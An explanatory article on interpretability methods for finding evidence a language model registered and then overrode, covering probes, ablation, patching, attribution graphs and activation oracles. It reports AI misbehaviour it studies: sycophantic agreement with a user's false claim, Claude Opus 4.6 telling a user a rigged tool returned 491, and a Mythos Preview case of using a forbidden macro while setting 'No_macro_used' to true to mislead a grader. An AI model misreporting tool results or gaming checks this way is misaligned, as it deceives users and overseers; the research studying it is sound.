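# Detecting evidence a language model registered and then overrode

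## What it means for a model to register evidence and override it

A large language model is a program that continues text, answering a question by adding one word or piece of a word at a time until the reply is complete. Some replies are wrong even though information pointing to the right answer was available in the question, an accompanying document or image, the result of a tool such as a search engine, or what the model retained from training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, look for that information inside the model during the run that produced the error. If they find it, the error has a cause other than a missing fact and needs a different fix from supplying that fact.

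Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model replies "Yes, Sydney." The same model correctly answers "Canberra" when the user asks neutrally. The conversation alone doesn't show whether the model registered that fact and overrode it when it agreed with the user, or didn't register it at all.

### From prompt to answer

The model cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position a running vector, the residual stream, collects what every layer contributes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream at layer ℓ as a sum:

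h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything the components of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons add to it. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to a later one, so a head might carry "Sydney" from the user's sentence to the point where the reply begins. Multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time and often supply facts learned in training.

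After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is two points higher than another's is about seven times as probable. Because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from the model's components, researchers can trace this difference in logits to the components that produced it. A related method, contrastive attribution, divides the difference among the words of the prompt.

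### Five histories and an omission

Suppose a model is asked neutrally for the capital of Australia, and it scores Canberra 9 and Sydney 6. If Sydney scores higher than Canberra once the user insists that Sydney is the capital, the change has at least five possible explanations.

If the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital is absent from the model's internal state throughout the run, the model never registered it. The evidence is unused if the vector at the word "Australia" holds the fact but no attention head carries it to where the reply forms. It is outweighed if it reaches the reply and raises Canberra's score, but the user's claim raises Sydney's score more. It is suppressed if some component responds to the fact by lowering Canberra's score. Finally, the user's claim may interfere so early that no layer ever favours Canberra, in which case the claim has prevented the answer from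 forming.

Invented scores show how these histories differ:

| History | Canberra / Sydney | What an intervention would do |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered | 5 / 11 | There is no Canberra fact to remove |
| Unused | 5 / 11 | Removing the fact changes neither score |
| Outweighed | 9 / 11 | Removing the fact drops Canberra to 5; the reply is still Sydney |
| Suppressed | 4 / 6 | Disabling the suppressing component returns Canberra to 9 and changes the reply |
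| Prevented from forming | 5 / 11 | Blocking the user's claim on its way to the reply restores 9 / 6 |

Three of the five rows end in identical scores, so researchers can't tell them apart without examining the model's internal computation. In the outweighed row, removing the fact changes the scores but not the reply, which is why researchers measure influence in scores rather than printed words. A real case can also fit more than one row, because "prevented from forming" describes an answer and the other labels describe evidence. For example, the fact that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra may be present in a run where the answer "Canberra" never forms.

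Omission concerns what the model writes rather than which answer it gives. The reply might discuss Sydney's harbour and size without mentioning Canberra, even though the model's internal state represents the Canberra fact throughout. Omission can occur when evidence is unused, outweighed or suppressed. It matters most in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because readers tend to take that text as an account of how the model reached the answer. Detecting an omission requires both the text and the internal state.

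### Tools that read the internal state

The logit lens applies the model's final conversion to token scores to a middle layer's vector, showing which token leads at that depth. If Canberra leads at a middle layer and Sydney leads at the last, the right answer formed and then lost its lead. This suggests that the evidence was outweighed or suppressed, and rules out an answer prevented from forming. If Canberra never leads, the cause remains unclear. Barez and colleagues warn that middle layers may hold information in a format that the final conversion misreads, so the lens can miss a fact that is present.

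A probe detects some of what the lens misses. Researchers collect internal vectors from many labelled examples, such as true and false statements about capitals, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. Then they apply it to the Sydney conversation. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that scored above 0.99 at recognising when a trigger in the prompt had set off a model's planted misbehaviour. That score measures only how well the detector sorts the runs, so it can't be used to infer what the model does with the signal.

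If a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can recover a fact, that is evidence that the model registered it, provided that controls rule out the classifier working out the answer by itself. The result doesn't show whether the model left the fact unused, gave other evidence more weight, or suppressed it, because the fact is present in the activations in all three cases. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the model didn't register the fact, since the activations may encode it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

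*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to produce one of about 50 candidate values. When the model chose wrongly, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The paper presents this as support for a "present but not used" account. But the probe result would be the same if the model had used the information to raise the right value's score and another value had still scored higher.

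Features, internal directions that each tend to stand for one concept, such as Australian cities or disagreement, give a finer-grained reading. Researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Like a probe's reading, an active "Canberra" feature in the Sydney run is evidence that the concept is present. The feature's label remains a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and observes the effect on the output.

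### Tools that change it

Only an intervention shows influence. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned this into a test: if a model uses some piece of information, removing it should make the model worse at the task. Where a probe reads the information along a direction w, the method subtracts that part of the internal vector h and lets the computation continue from what is left:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

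The experiments showed that a probe can read a property with high accuracy although the model does not rely on it for its task.

Removing a component or a signal in this way is called ablation, and it can distinguish between processes that give the same probe result. If removing the Canberra fact lowers Canberra's score, the fact was supporting the right answer and something outweighed it. If the score rises, some component was probably using the fact against the right answer. If the score doesn't change, that suggests the model didn't use the fact. This last inference is the least secure because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information or another route through the network can keep the behaviour intact.

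In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the information present in a model with the information that influences its answers. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, as it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They broke an existing truth probe into features and ranked those features twice, by how closely each matched the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers. Ablating an equal number that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

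The contrast shrank to 12.2% versus 8.5% on statements not used in the ranking, so the evidence for the ordering is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap. The ablation changed some answers but did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers moved from "True" to "False" and only 4 moved the other way, and accuracy did not improve.

Activation patching substitutes where ablation removes. Researchers run the neutral question, save the internal state at one spot, and insert it at the same spot in the Sydney run. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, score the result as a fraction of full recovery:

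recovery = (patched gap − Sydney gap) / (neutral gap − Sydney gap)

The gap is Canberra's logit minus Sydney's. If the gap is 3 on the neutral prompt and −6 when the user claims Sydney, a patch that makes the two logits equal scores (0 + 6) / (3 + 6), or about 0.67. Repeating the patch at each layer shows how deep in the model the damage occurs. If a patch restores Canberra at a layer where the logit lens still shows no favourite, the user's claim had already altered the state before any answer emerged. One would expect this when the claim prevents an answer from forming. Patching single heads can also identify those that may be responsible for suppression.

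Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal vectors, or subtracts it, at a strength the researcher sets. One way to find a direction is to take the difference between the average vector from runs where the model keeps to the right answer and the average from runs where it gives way. If steering along that direction turns "Sydney" into "Canberra", the direction can influence the answer. This is still poor evidence for any one of the five histories, because the direction may not have influenced the original run, and strong steering may work through a route the model does not normally use.

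### Where the idea came from

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find what a model has learned without telling the probe which answers are correct. They wrote out each yes-no question with both answers. For Australia, the pair would be "Is Canberra the capital? Yes" and the same question with "No". They then trained a probe to give each version a probability p of being true, minimising

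[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Averaged over five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. The result that illustrates hidden knowledge came from a single model, UnifiedQA. When the prompt included a series of wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, according to a footnote, correctly answered questions in the prompt had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have dropped because the prompt was unusual rather than because it contained false answers.

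In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification examples with wrong labels and used the logit lens to trace the failure through the layers. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, accuracy after true and false examples was similar until about layer 13 and then diverged. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. The middle layers therefore held better answers than the full model gave, though their accuracy was still far below the 65.5% the full model reached after true examples.

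The researchers also ablated five late attention heads that attended to the false labels, which closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average. On a toy task, those heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. It looks like the evidence for the correct label was outweighed, but this is a relative score, so it can't rule out that the heads also lowered the correct label's logit.

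Later work has tested both the claim that such methods find knowledge and the account of what overrides that knowledge. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe perfectly satisfies the Burns method's criteria. They also added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to film reviews, and the method learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the Australian conversation, a probe of this type might report the user's view of the capital.

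The Burns method also has practical weaknesses. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that the method's training does not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), another label-free method scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for the Burns method.

The difficulty remains even when a probe is trained on labelled questions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained such a probe for "factuality" and replayed conversations to Google's Gemma 3. The probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but its classifications reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, so that it marked false answers as factual. A persistent user might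 therefore reverse the output of a probe that worked well on neutral prompts.

The Halawi pattern, in which the right answer leads midway through the layers and then loses, does not hold everywhere. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that after a user states a wrong opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. Chen and colleagues patched the same model and detected the opinion's effect from about layer 12, before the lens showed any answer, which is consistent with the opinion preventing the correct answer from forming. When the user named no alternative and only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of attention heads mattered. Probes could read the correct answer from several of these heads, and patching in the heads' earlier state, from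 before the challenge, moved the model back toward that answer. The researchers infer that these heads suppress the answer they carry.

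## Two competing answers inside Claude Opus 4.6

Most of the experiments described so far used open models and questions that researchers had designed to create a conflict. Anthropic has traced two conflicts in its commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 and describes them in the *System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published alongside the model in February 2026. In one, the model worked out a correct number but attributed it to a tool that had returned a different one. In the other, which happened during training, it worked out a correct number but kept writing a wrong one.

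### The tool that returned 492

An automated audit, in which one AI model puts another through many test conversations, found that when a tool returned an inaccurate or surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes claimed that it had returned the expected one. Anthropic closely examined one case in which the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491 and didn't mention any conflict.

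*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives more detail about this case. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, so the user could not have caught the substitution. It also told the model to report results accurately, which ruled the substitution out.

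The sum was right, but the report about the tool was false and would lead someone checking whether the tool worked to believe that it did.

Anthropic's researchers initially found features related to bugs and deception in the model, so they investigated whether it had intended to deceive. To find out what had produced "491", they computed an attribution graph, which maps the steps by which features inside the model lead to one output token.

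### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A single neuron in a multilayer perceptron usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so a map of neurons would be unreadable. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then replace the perceptrons with this network, which gives a replacement model whose parts people can label. The replacement model is a rough copy of the original, and the largest one built for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

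To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the copy gets wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws from each earlier one, at the values from the original run. The copy's outputs now match the original's exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature or logit is a simple sum. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is

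contribution = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is and w_(s→t) is the combined strength of the direct paths from s to t.

Invented numbers can illustrate this for the arithmetic problem. Suppose an "ends in 91" feature has activity 5 and a weight of 0.8 towards the logit for 491, so it adds 4 to that logit. An "ends in 92" feature has activity 6 and a weight of 0.5 towards the logit for 492, so it adds 3. If nothing else separates the two numbers, the logit for 491 is higher by 1. Deleting the "ends in 92" feature would widen the gap to 4 and leave the reply unchanged.

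A full graph can have millions of these connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the parts that most affect the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They then strengthen or weaken features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results mostly matched the predictions. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a related kind of feature dictionary, a weakly causal crosscoder. Researchers can also build attribution graphs by relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through the network.

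Ameisen and colleagues point out that, because attention is frozen, the graph accounts for the information that attention heads moved from one position to another but doesn't explain why they moved it.

### Two routes to the reply

The graph for Opus 4.6 contained two routes that favoured different numbers. On one, the "ends in 92" feature was active at the tool's output, and attention carried that information to the reply, where it promoted 492. The other began before the tool call, at the description of the program in the user's message, where the model had already computed 491 and an "ends in 91" feature was active. When the model wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's output.

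The graph therefore suggests that the tool result was registered and then outweighed. It shows no sign of suppression, because no component in the published graph responds to "492" and acts against it. But the graph is calculated from a copy of the model, and Anthropic's account of the episode includes no ablation. A more direct test would be to remove the "ends in 91" feature from the model itself and see whether the reply changed to 492.

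### What happened after the model wrote 491

Features representing deception and mistakes became active after the model wrote the substituted number. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a language model that turns another model's internal vectors into a written description. At the token after "491", the description included the phrase "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." The researchers also had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message. Some of these messages questioned the number, for example "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

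Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of the same conversation refer to deception at the misreported answer, "491", but not at the tokens before it. A model chooses each token from the internal state at the previous position, and only then takes the chosen token as input. The state at "491" therefore forms after the model has chosen "491", so whatever first appears there can't have caused the choice.

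How much weight these descriptions can bear depends on how the oracle learned to write them.

### How activation oracles learn, and how they mislead

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a question, such as whether a statement is true, along with some placeholder tokens. Early in the copy's computation, they add a vector v recorded from the original model to the copy's own vector h at each placeholder:

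h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there, so the oracle can accept vectors from different layers without adjustment.

Training uses about a million examples. In about 600,000, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the passage that produced the vectors. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 64,000 come from conversations in which an instruction gave the assistant a personality or a constraint, and the oracle answers questions about that instruction.

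An oracle could do well on much of this by reconstructing the text from the vectors and then reasoning about it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether oracles could report information that a model had learned in training but that never appeared in the prompt. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the models' internals.

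In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a name. The oracles identified about 14% of attributes, such as a favourite food, for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Copies of the open models without oracle training identified about 5%. The open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts correctly, though their accuracy fell to nearly chance on yes-or-no versions. Oracles can therefore find information that isn't in the text, but they often miss facts that the model can produce when asked. If an oracle finds no deception, that is only weak evidence that the model represented none.

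Oracles also make things up. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles answer even when they have little information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by as much as 10%. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a question gives the oracle a cue to build a plausible story around.

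The oracle that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 receives no question. It gets one vector and writes 256 tokens of free description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who call this kind of system a natural language autoencoder, explain the training. One copy of the model turns a vector h into a text z. A second copy sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector, producing ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. They measure success as

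fraction explained = 1 − (average error / variance of the vectors)

where 0 means that the rebuilt vectors are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This guards against descriptions that have nothing to do with the vector, but it doesn't reward them for being true. The descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but there is no such record for claims about what the model believes or intends.

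An editing experiment suggests that at least some descriptions capture information that affects what the model writes. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's internal state. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

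### Whether the substitution was deliberate

Anthropic concludes that the model reported 491 because it attended to its earlier calculation, without intending to deceive. It also concludes that the model then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading. The evidence for these two conclusions differs.

There are two arguments against intent: the graph shows a sufficient cause that involves no plan, and nothing about deception appears before the number. Both arguments have gaps. The graph shows that attention favoured the earlier answer, but not why, because it holds attention fixed. If the model had registered that the tool was wrong, or that the user couldn't see its output, this could have changed where the heads attended without appearing in the graph as a connection. The absence of earlier references to deception is weaker evidence than it seems, because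 the descriptions come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In an audit of a different model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from just before the midpoint mentioned a concept that descriptions from the two-thirds depth never did.

The testers could narrow this down by running the same problem with the tool's output visible to the user. If the model then reported 492, that would suggest the chance of being caught affected its reply, and would make a simple mix-up between two numbers a less likely explanation. Neither account of the episode describes such a comparison. For now, an unplanned substitution is the better-supported reading, but it isn't established.

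Features, descriptions and simulated user messages together give good evidence that the model registered the discrepancy once it had written "491". The system prompt presented the tool's output as hidden from the user, so a real user would have had no particular reason to doubt the number. The doubt in the simulated messages probably came from information that only the model had. But people often ask "are you sure?" about correct answers, so the messages would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had reported how often they express doubt when the tool really does return 491.

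It is harder to show that the model interpreted its own behaviour as deceptive. Another part of the oracle's description at the token after "491" reads "the assistant is attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". The answer was correct and the false statement was about the tool, so the description captures the theme but misses the detail, as these descriptions often do. Its wording also suggests intent, which Anthropic rejects in its interpretation. It seems safer to conclude that the model represented the text as the kind in which someone deceives, and to leave open whether it represented itself as having deceived.

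The graph also doesn't explain why the later signal failed to change the reply. After registering the discrepancy, the model could have added that the tool had actually returned 492, but it didn't. Nobody has traced what happened to this second piece of registered evidence, which may have been unused or outweighed.

### Answer thrashing

During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes swung back and forth between two answers and wrote in an increasingly agitated way. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle, S. It reaches the equation

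−½ S = −12

and multiplies both sides by −2, which gives S = 24. Then it writes 48. It notices the mistake, recalculates 24 and writes 48 again. It complains that it keeps writing 48 by accident and suggests that a demon has possessed it. Near the end it derives 24 once more, and in the next line gives the final answer as 48.

The cause was an incorrect label in the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader compares its answer with a stored label, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. On this problem, the model had received more reward for answering 48 than for answering 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with incorrect labels.

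An attribution graph traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature. Ameisen and colleagues use "say X" labels for features that mainly promote a particular output token. The "say 48" feature was active while the model was reading the problem, before it had done any algebra. An activation oracle applied to a token in the problem statement produced a description that included "the standard answer is 48". Both results indicate that the model had memorised an answer to this problem and retrieved it while reading the problem.

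The model's chain of thought contains the calculation that gives 24, so no probe is needed to show that the model registered the evidence for that answer. The calculation also had some influence, since the model repeatedly returned to 24 and corrected itself. The model may have swung between 24 and 48 because the two numbers had similar logits. Models usually pick the next token at random according to its probability, so if the logit for 48 were one point higher than the logit for 24, the model would still pick 24 about a quarter of the time.

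The graph shows where the support for 48 came from, but not what happened to the support for 24 in the last line. The memorised answer may have outweighed the calculation, or something may have suppressed the calculation. Ablating the "say 48" feature would show whether the memorised answer alone kept the model from answering 24, but Anthropic reports no such test.

Anthropic also found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in these episodes. The feature was also active in many long chains of thought that showed no distress, so it isn't enough on its own to detect an overridden calculation. In an interview before release, one instance of the model described thrashing as its own computation "being overridden by something external to its reasoning". That matches the graph, but the interviewers had shown some instances drafts of the system card, so the remark may repeat Anthropic's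 explanation.

### An early answer wins both times

| | Tool result | Answer thrashing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that lost | The tool's output, 492 | The written calculation, 24 |
| What defeated it | A calculation made while reading the question, 491 | An answer memorised in training, 48 |
| Was the final number correct? | Yes | No |
| Does the text reveal the conflict? | No | Yes, repeatedly |

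In both episodes, the number that prevailed was available while the model was reading the problem, and the conflicting evidence arrived later. The early answer was a sound calculation in one case and a memorised error in the other. Training the model to defer to later evidence would therefore have made it report the tool's output accurately and helped it settle on 24, but it would also have led a user who only wanted the sum to accept the incorrect 492. In the tool episode, the model needed to distinguish the correct answer from what the tool returned.

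The thrashing is also easier to detect than the misreported tool result. Anyone reading the chain of thought would notice the thrashing, but the misreported result looks like an ordinary correct answer, so a monitor would have to compare the reply with the tool's output to catch it.

### Later Claude models

Answer thrashing appeared again in Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's April 2026 system card, Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, some 70% less often than during the training of Opus 4.6. In most cases the model recovered and completed the task, but occasionally it gave up and returned something empty. Thrashing occurred on variable names in code as well as on numerical answers, so wrong labels can't account for all of it. Anthropic now suggests that any memorised sequence may be enough to cause it. Across 40 examples, internal representations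 of negative emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong word and returned to normal once it recovered.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, includes a training transcript that shows superficially similar behaviour. The model announces a "FINAL" choice of network addresses to support, changes its mind, swears and announces another. Anthropic describes this as sustained uncertainty and frustration. The model kept reconsidering which option was best, whereas in thrashing it had settled on one word but wrote another. Both the uncertainty and the outbursts became less common by the end of training. Anthropic believes the model had not simply learned to hide them, because it had not been penalised for expressing them.

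Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flaws in code unreported. A case from Mythos Preview, however, looks more deliberate than the misreported 491. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are stored shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's internal state presented the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's written output contained none of that reasoning.

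## Tracing which words in a prompt counted against the model's error

The attribution graphs that Anthropic drew for Opus 4.6 depend on a second network trained to imitate the model, and each one takes an expert to read. Contrastive attribution takes less work and needs only the model itself. It scores every word of the input by how far that word pushed the model towards the token it wrote and away from a better one. Words that pushed the other way get negative scores. For the reply that reported 491, the method would estimate how much the tool's result of 492 reduced the model's preference for 491 over 492.

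*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to mistakes by small models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. The mistakes came from standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent work, and nobody had planted a conflict in the prompts. The study can therefore suggest how often an instruction that a model broke had counted against the error.

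### Why this word and not that one

Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced contrastive explanations of language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In their example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A method that scores each word's influence on "barking" gives most of the credit to "from", because a verb ending in "-ing" has to follow it. But "crying" would fit just as well. The credit moved to "dog" when Yin and Neubig asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", and to "stop" when they asked why it preferred "barking" to "walking".

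Tan and colleagues ask the same kind of question about errors. The quantity they explain is

Δℓ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the better token

which is positive whenever the wrong token wins. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the grammar of the sentence, cancels out.

A score for a word's influence is often called its saliency, and some kinds of saliency can't reveal opposing evidence. One common kind starts from the gradient of Δℓ, which measures how Δℓ would respond to small changes in the vector for a word, and takes the gradient's overall size. A size is never negative, so a word that strongly supports the error looks the same as a word that strongly opposes it. Yin and Neubig left this score out of a test with human readers partly because it gives no direction. They also used a signed score,

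saliency of word i = (gradient of Δℓ with respect to x_i) · x_i

where x_i is the word's vector. A negative saliency means that the word favoured the better token. A more direct measure is to erase the word and see how Δℓ changes, but this takes a separate run for every word.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) measures how much each word contributed to the logit difference. Tan and colleagues compute such contributions by layer-wise relevance propagation.

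### Dividing the gap among the words

The method starts with Δℓ at the output and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the input words. On the way, each unit hands its share, called relevance, to its own inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule for an ordinary layer, which apart from a small constant that keeps the division stable is

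R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

Here z_i is the value of input i, w_ij is the weight connecting it to unit j, z_j is that unit's value and R_j is the unit's relevance. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 3 and a value of 3, which is the sum of contributions of 5 and −2. Its inputs then get relevances of (5/3) × 3 = 5 and (−2/3) × 3 = −2. These add up to the unit's relevance of 3, and the input that lowered the unit's value has negative relevance.

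Attention needs a further rule because a head's output is the product of how strongly the head attends to a position and the information it takes from there. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention strengths as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the information. AttnLRP, the variant Tan and colleagues chose, splits the relevance equally between the two. It can therefore credit a word for changing where a head attended. Anthropic's graphs leave out this influence because they freeze attention.

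### The same error from different evidence

Suppose two people ask a model for a birthday greeting without exclamation marks, and the second also asks it to sound really excited. Both times the model writes "Happy birthday!", though a full stop would have been the better token. In both runs the exclamation mark scores 3 points higher than the full stop. The relevances below are invented.

| Part of the input | First prompt | Second prompt |
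|---|---|---|
| "birthday greeting" | +2 | +3 |
| "really excited" | (absent) | +4 |
| "without exclamation marks" | 0 | −5 |
| "Happy birthday", already written | +1 | +1 |
| Total, Δℓ | 3 | 3 |

In the first run the instruction made no net difference, so it looks unused or never registered. In the second it took 5 points off the exclamation mark's lead, but the rest of the input outweighed it by adding 8. An unsigned score would give the instruction in the second run a 5, the largest number in the column, and a reader might conclude that the instruction had caused the error.

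The two prompts also need different fixes. If the relevances are accurate, deleting "really excited" from the second prompt would turn a lead of 3 into a deficit of 1, and the model would write a full stop. The first prompt has no competing phrase to delete, so the person would have to reword the instruction so that it has some effect.

A relevance of zero is harder to interpret than a large negative value. One head might use a word in the instruction to lower the exclamation mark's score by 4 while another uses it to raise the score by 4, so the word's total would be zero even though both heads used it. Relevance can also be positive, which would mean that mentioning exclamation marks made one more likely.

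Negative credit can be a clue to suppression when a word might be expected to support the prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) examines sentences in which a name occurs twice, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In three of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, the second "John" received negative credit for predicting another "John", because paths leading from it lowered that name's score.

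### A comma and a pair of brackets

One of the real prompts asks for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan, with no commas in the reply. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where the better token was " and". Tan and colleagues found no negative relevance on the word "commas" in this model. When they scored the same choice in Qwen3-4B, which is about seven times larger, the word had clear negative relevance.

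This resembles the first birthday prompt, and the paper classes it as a failure to give a relevant word enough weight. But a word with "no negative relevance" could have either positive relevance or none. The paper also compares methods on the same sentence, and reports that AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If those words mattered to the choice and did not count against the comma, they probably counted in its favour. In that case the small model did use the instruction, but may have registered its topic without the prohibition. Deleting the instruction and measuring any change in the comma's lead would help to settle this.

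In another case, the prompt contains plain evidence against the model's error. The user asked for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, such as "<<American Tonic>>". The next sentence of the prompt began with "First" and told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly and should then have started its answer. Tan and colleagues chose "<<" as the better next token, but the model wrote "First", the word that follows the request in the prompt.

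Both "<<" and "brackets" had substantial negative relevance, yet the model scored "First" 5.25 points above "<<", making it about 190 times as probable. To see how, the researchers used relevance propagation to build an attribution graph, which traced how much of the gap passed through each token position at each of the model's 28 layers. In the lower layers, the support from "First" and the opposition from "<<" grew at similar rates. At layer 16 the opposition jumped from 6.72 to 14.0, as the contribution from "brackets such as" moved to the "<<" position, and it briefly exceeded the support. "First" then made large contributions to the final position, where the model predicts the next token, at layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" did so at layers 22 and 24, but the total from "First" was larger.

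So the model registered the request for brackets, carried it to the place where the reply was forming, and still wrote the wrong word. That fits outweighed evidence better than any other explanation, and the published graph shows no sign of a component that detected "<<" and suppressed it. But the graph doesn't include an intervention. The case would be considerably stronger if masking the words about brackets made "First" lead by much more than 5.25.

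### Which failures the method could use

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures from IFEval, GAIA2, MATH and EvalPlus. In the IFEval failures, models broke instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated apps, with inputs that average more than 12,000 tokens. MATH and EvalPlus cover mathematics and programming.

| Test | Failures collected | Usable |
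|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% |

To score a failure, the researchers needed a wrong token and a better one. Four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The better token was the highest-ranked alternative that put the answer back on a correct course when it replaced the wrong one. The wrong token also had to lead the better one by more than 1 point, making it at least 2.7 times as probable.

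The recovery rule removed the most cases. On IFEval and GAIA2, the team excluded about two-thirds of all failures because they could not find a token that met the rule. On EvalPlus, they excluded 43% at an earlier step because they could not identify where the error began.

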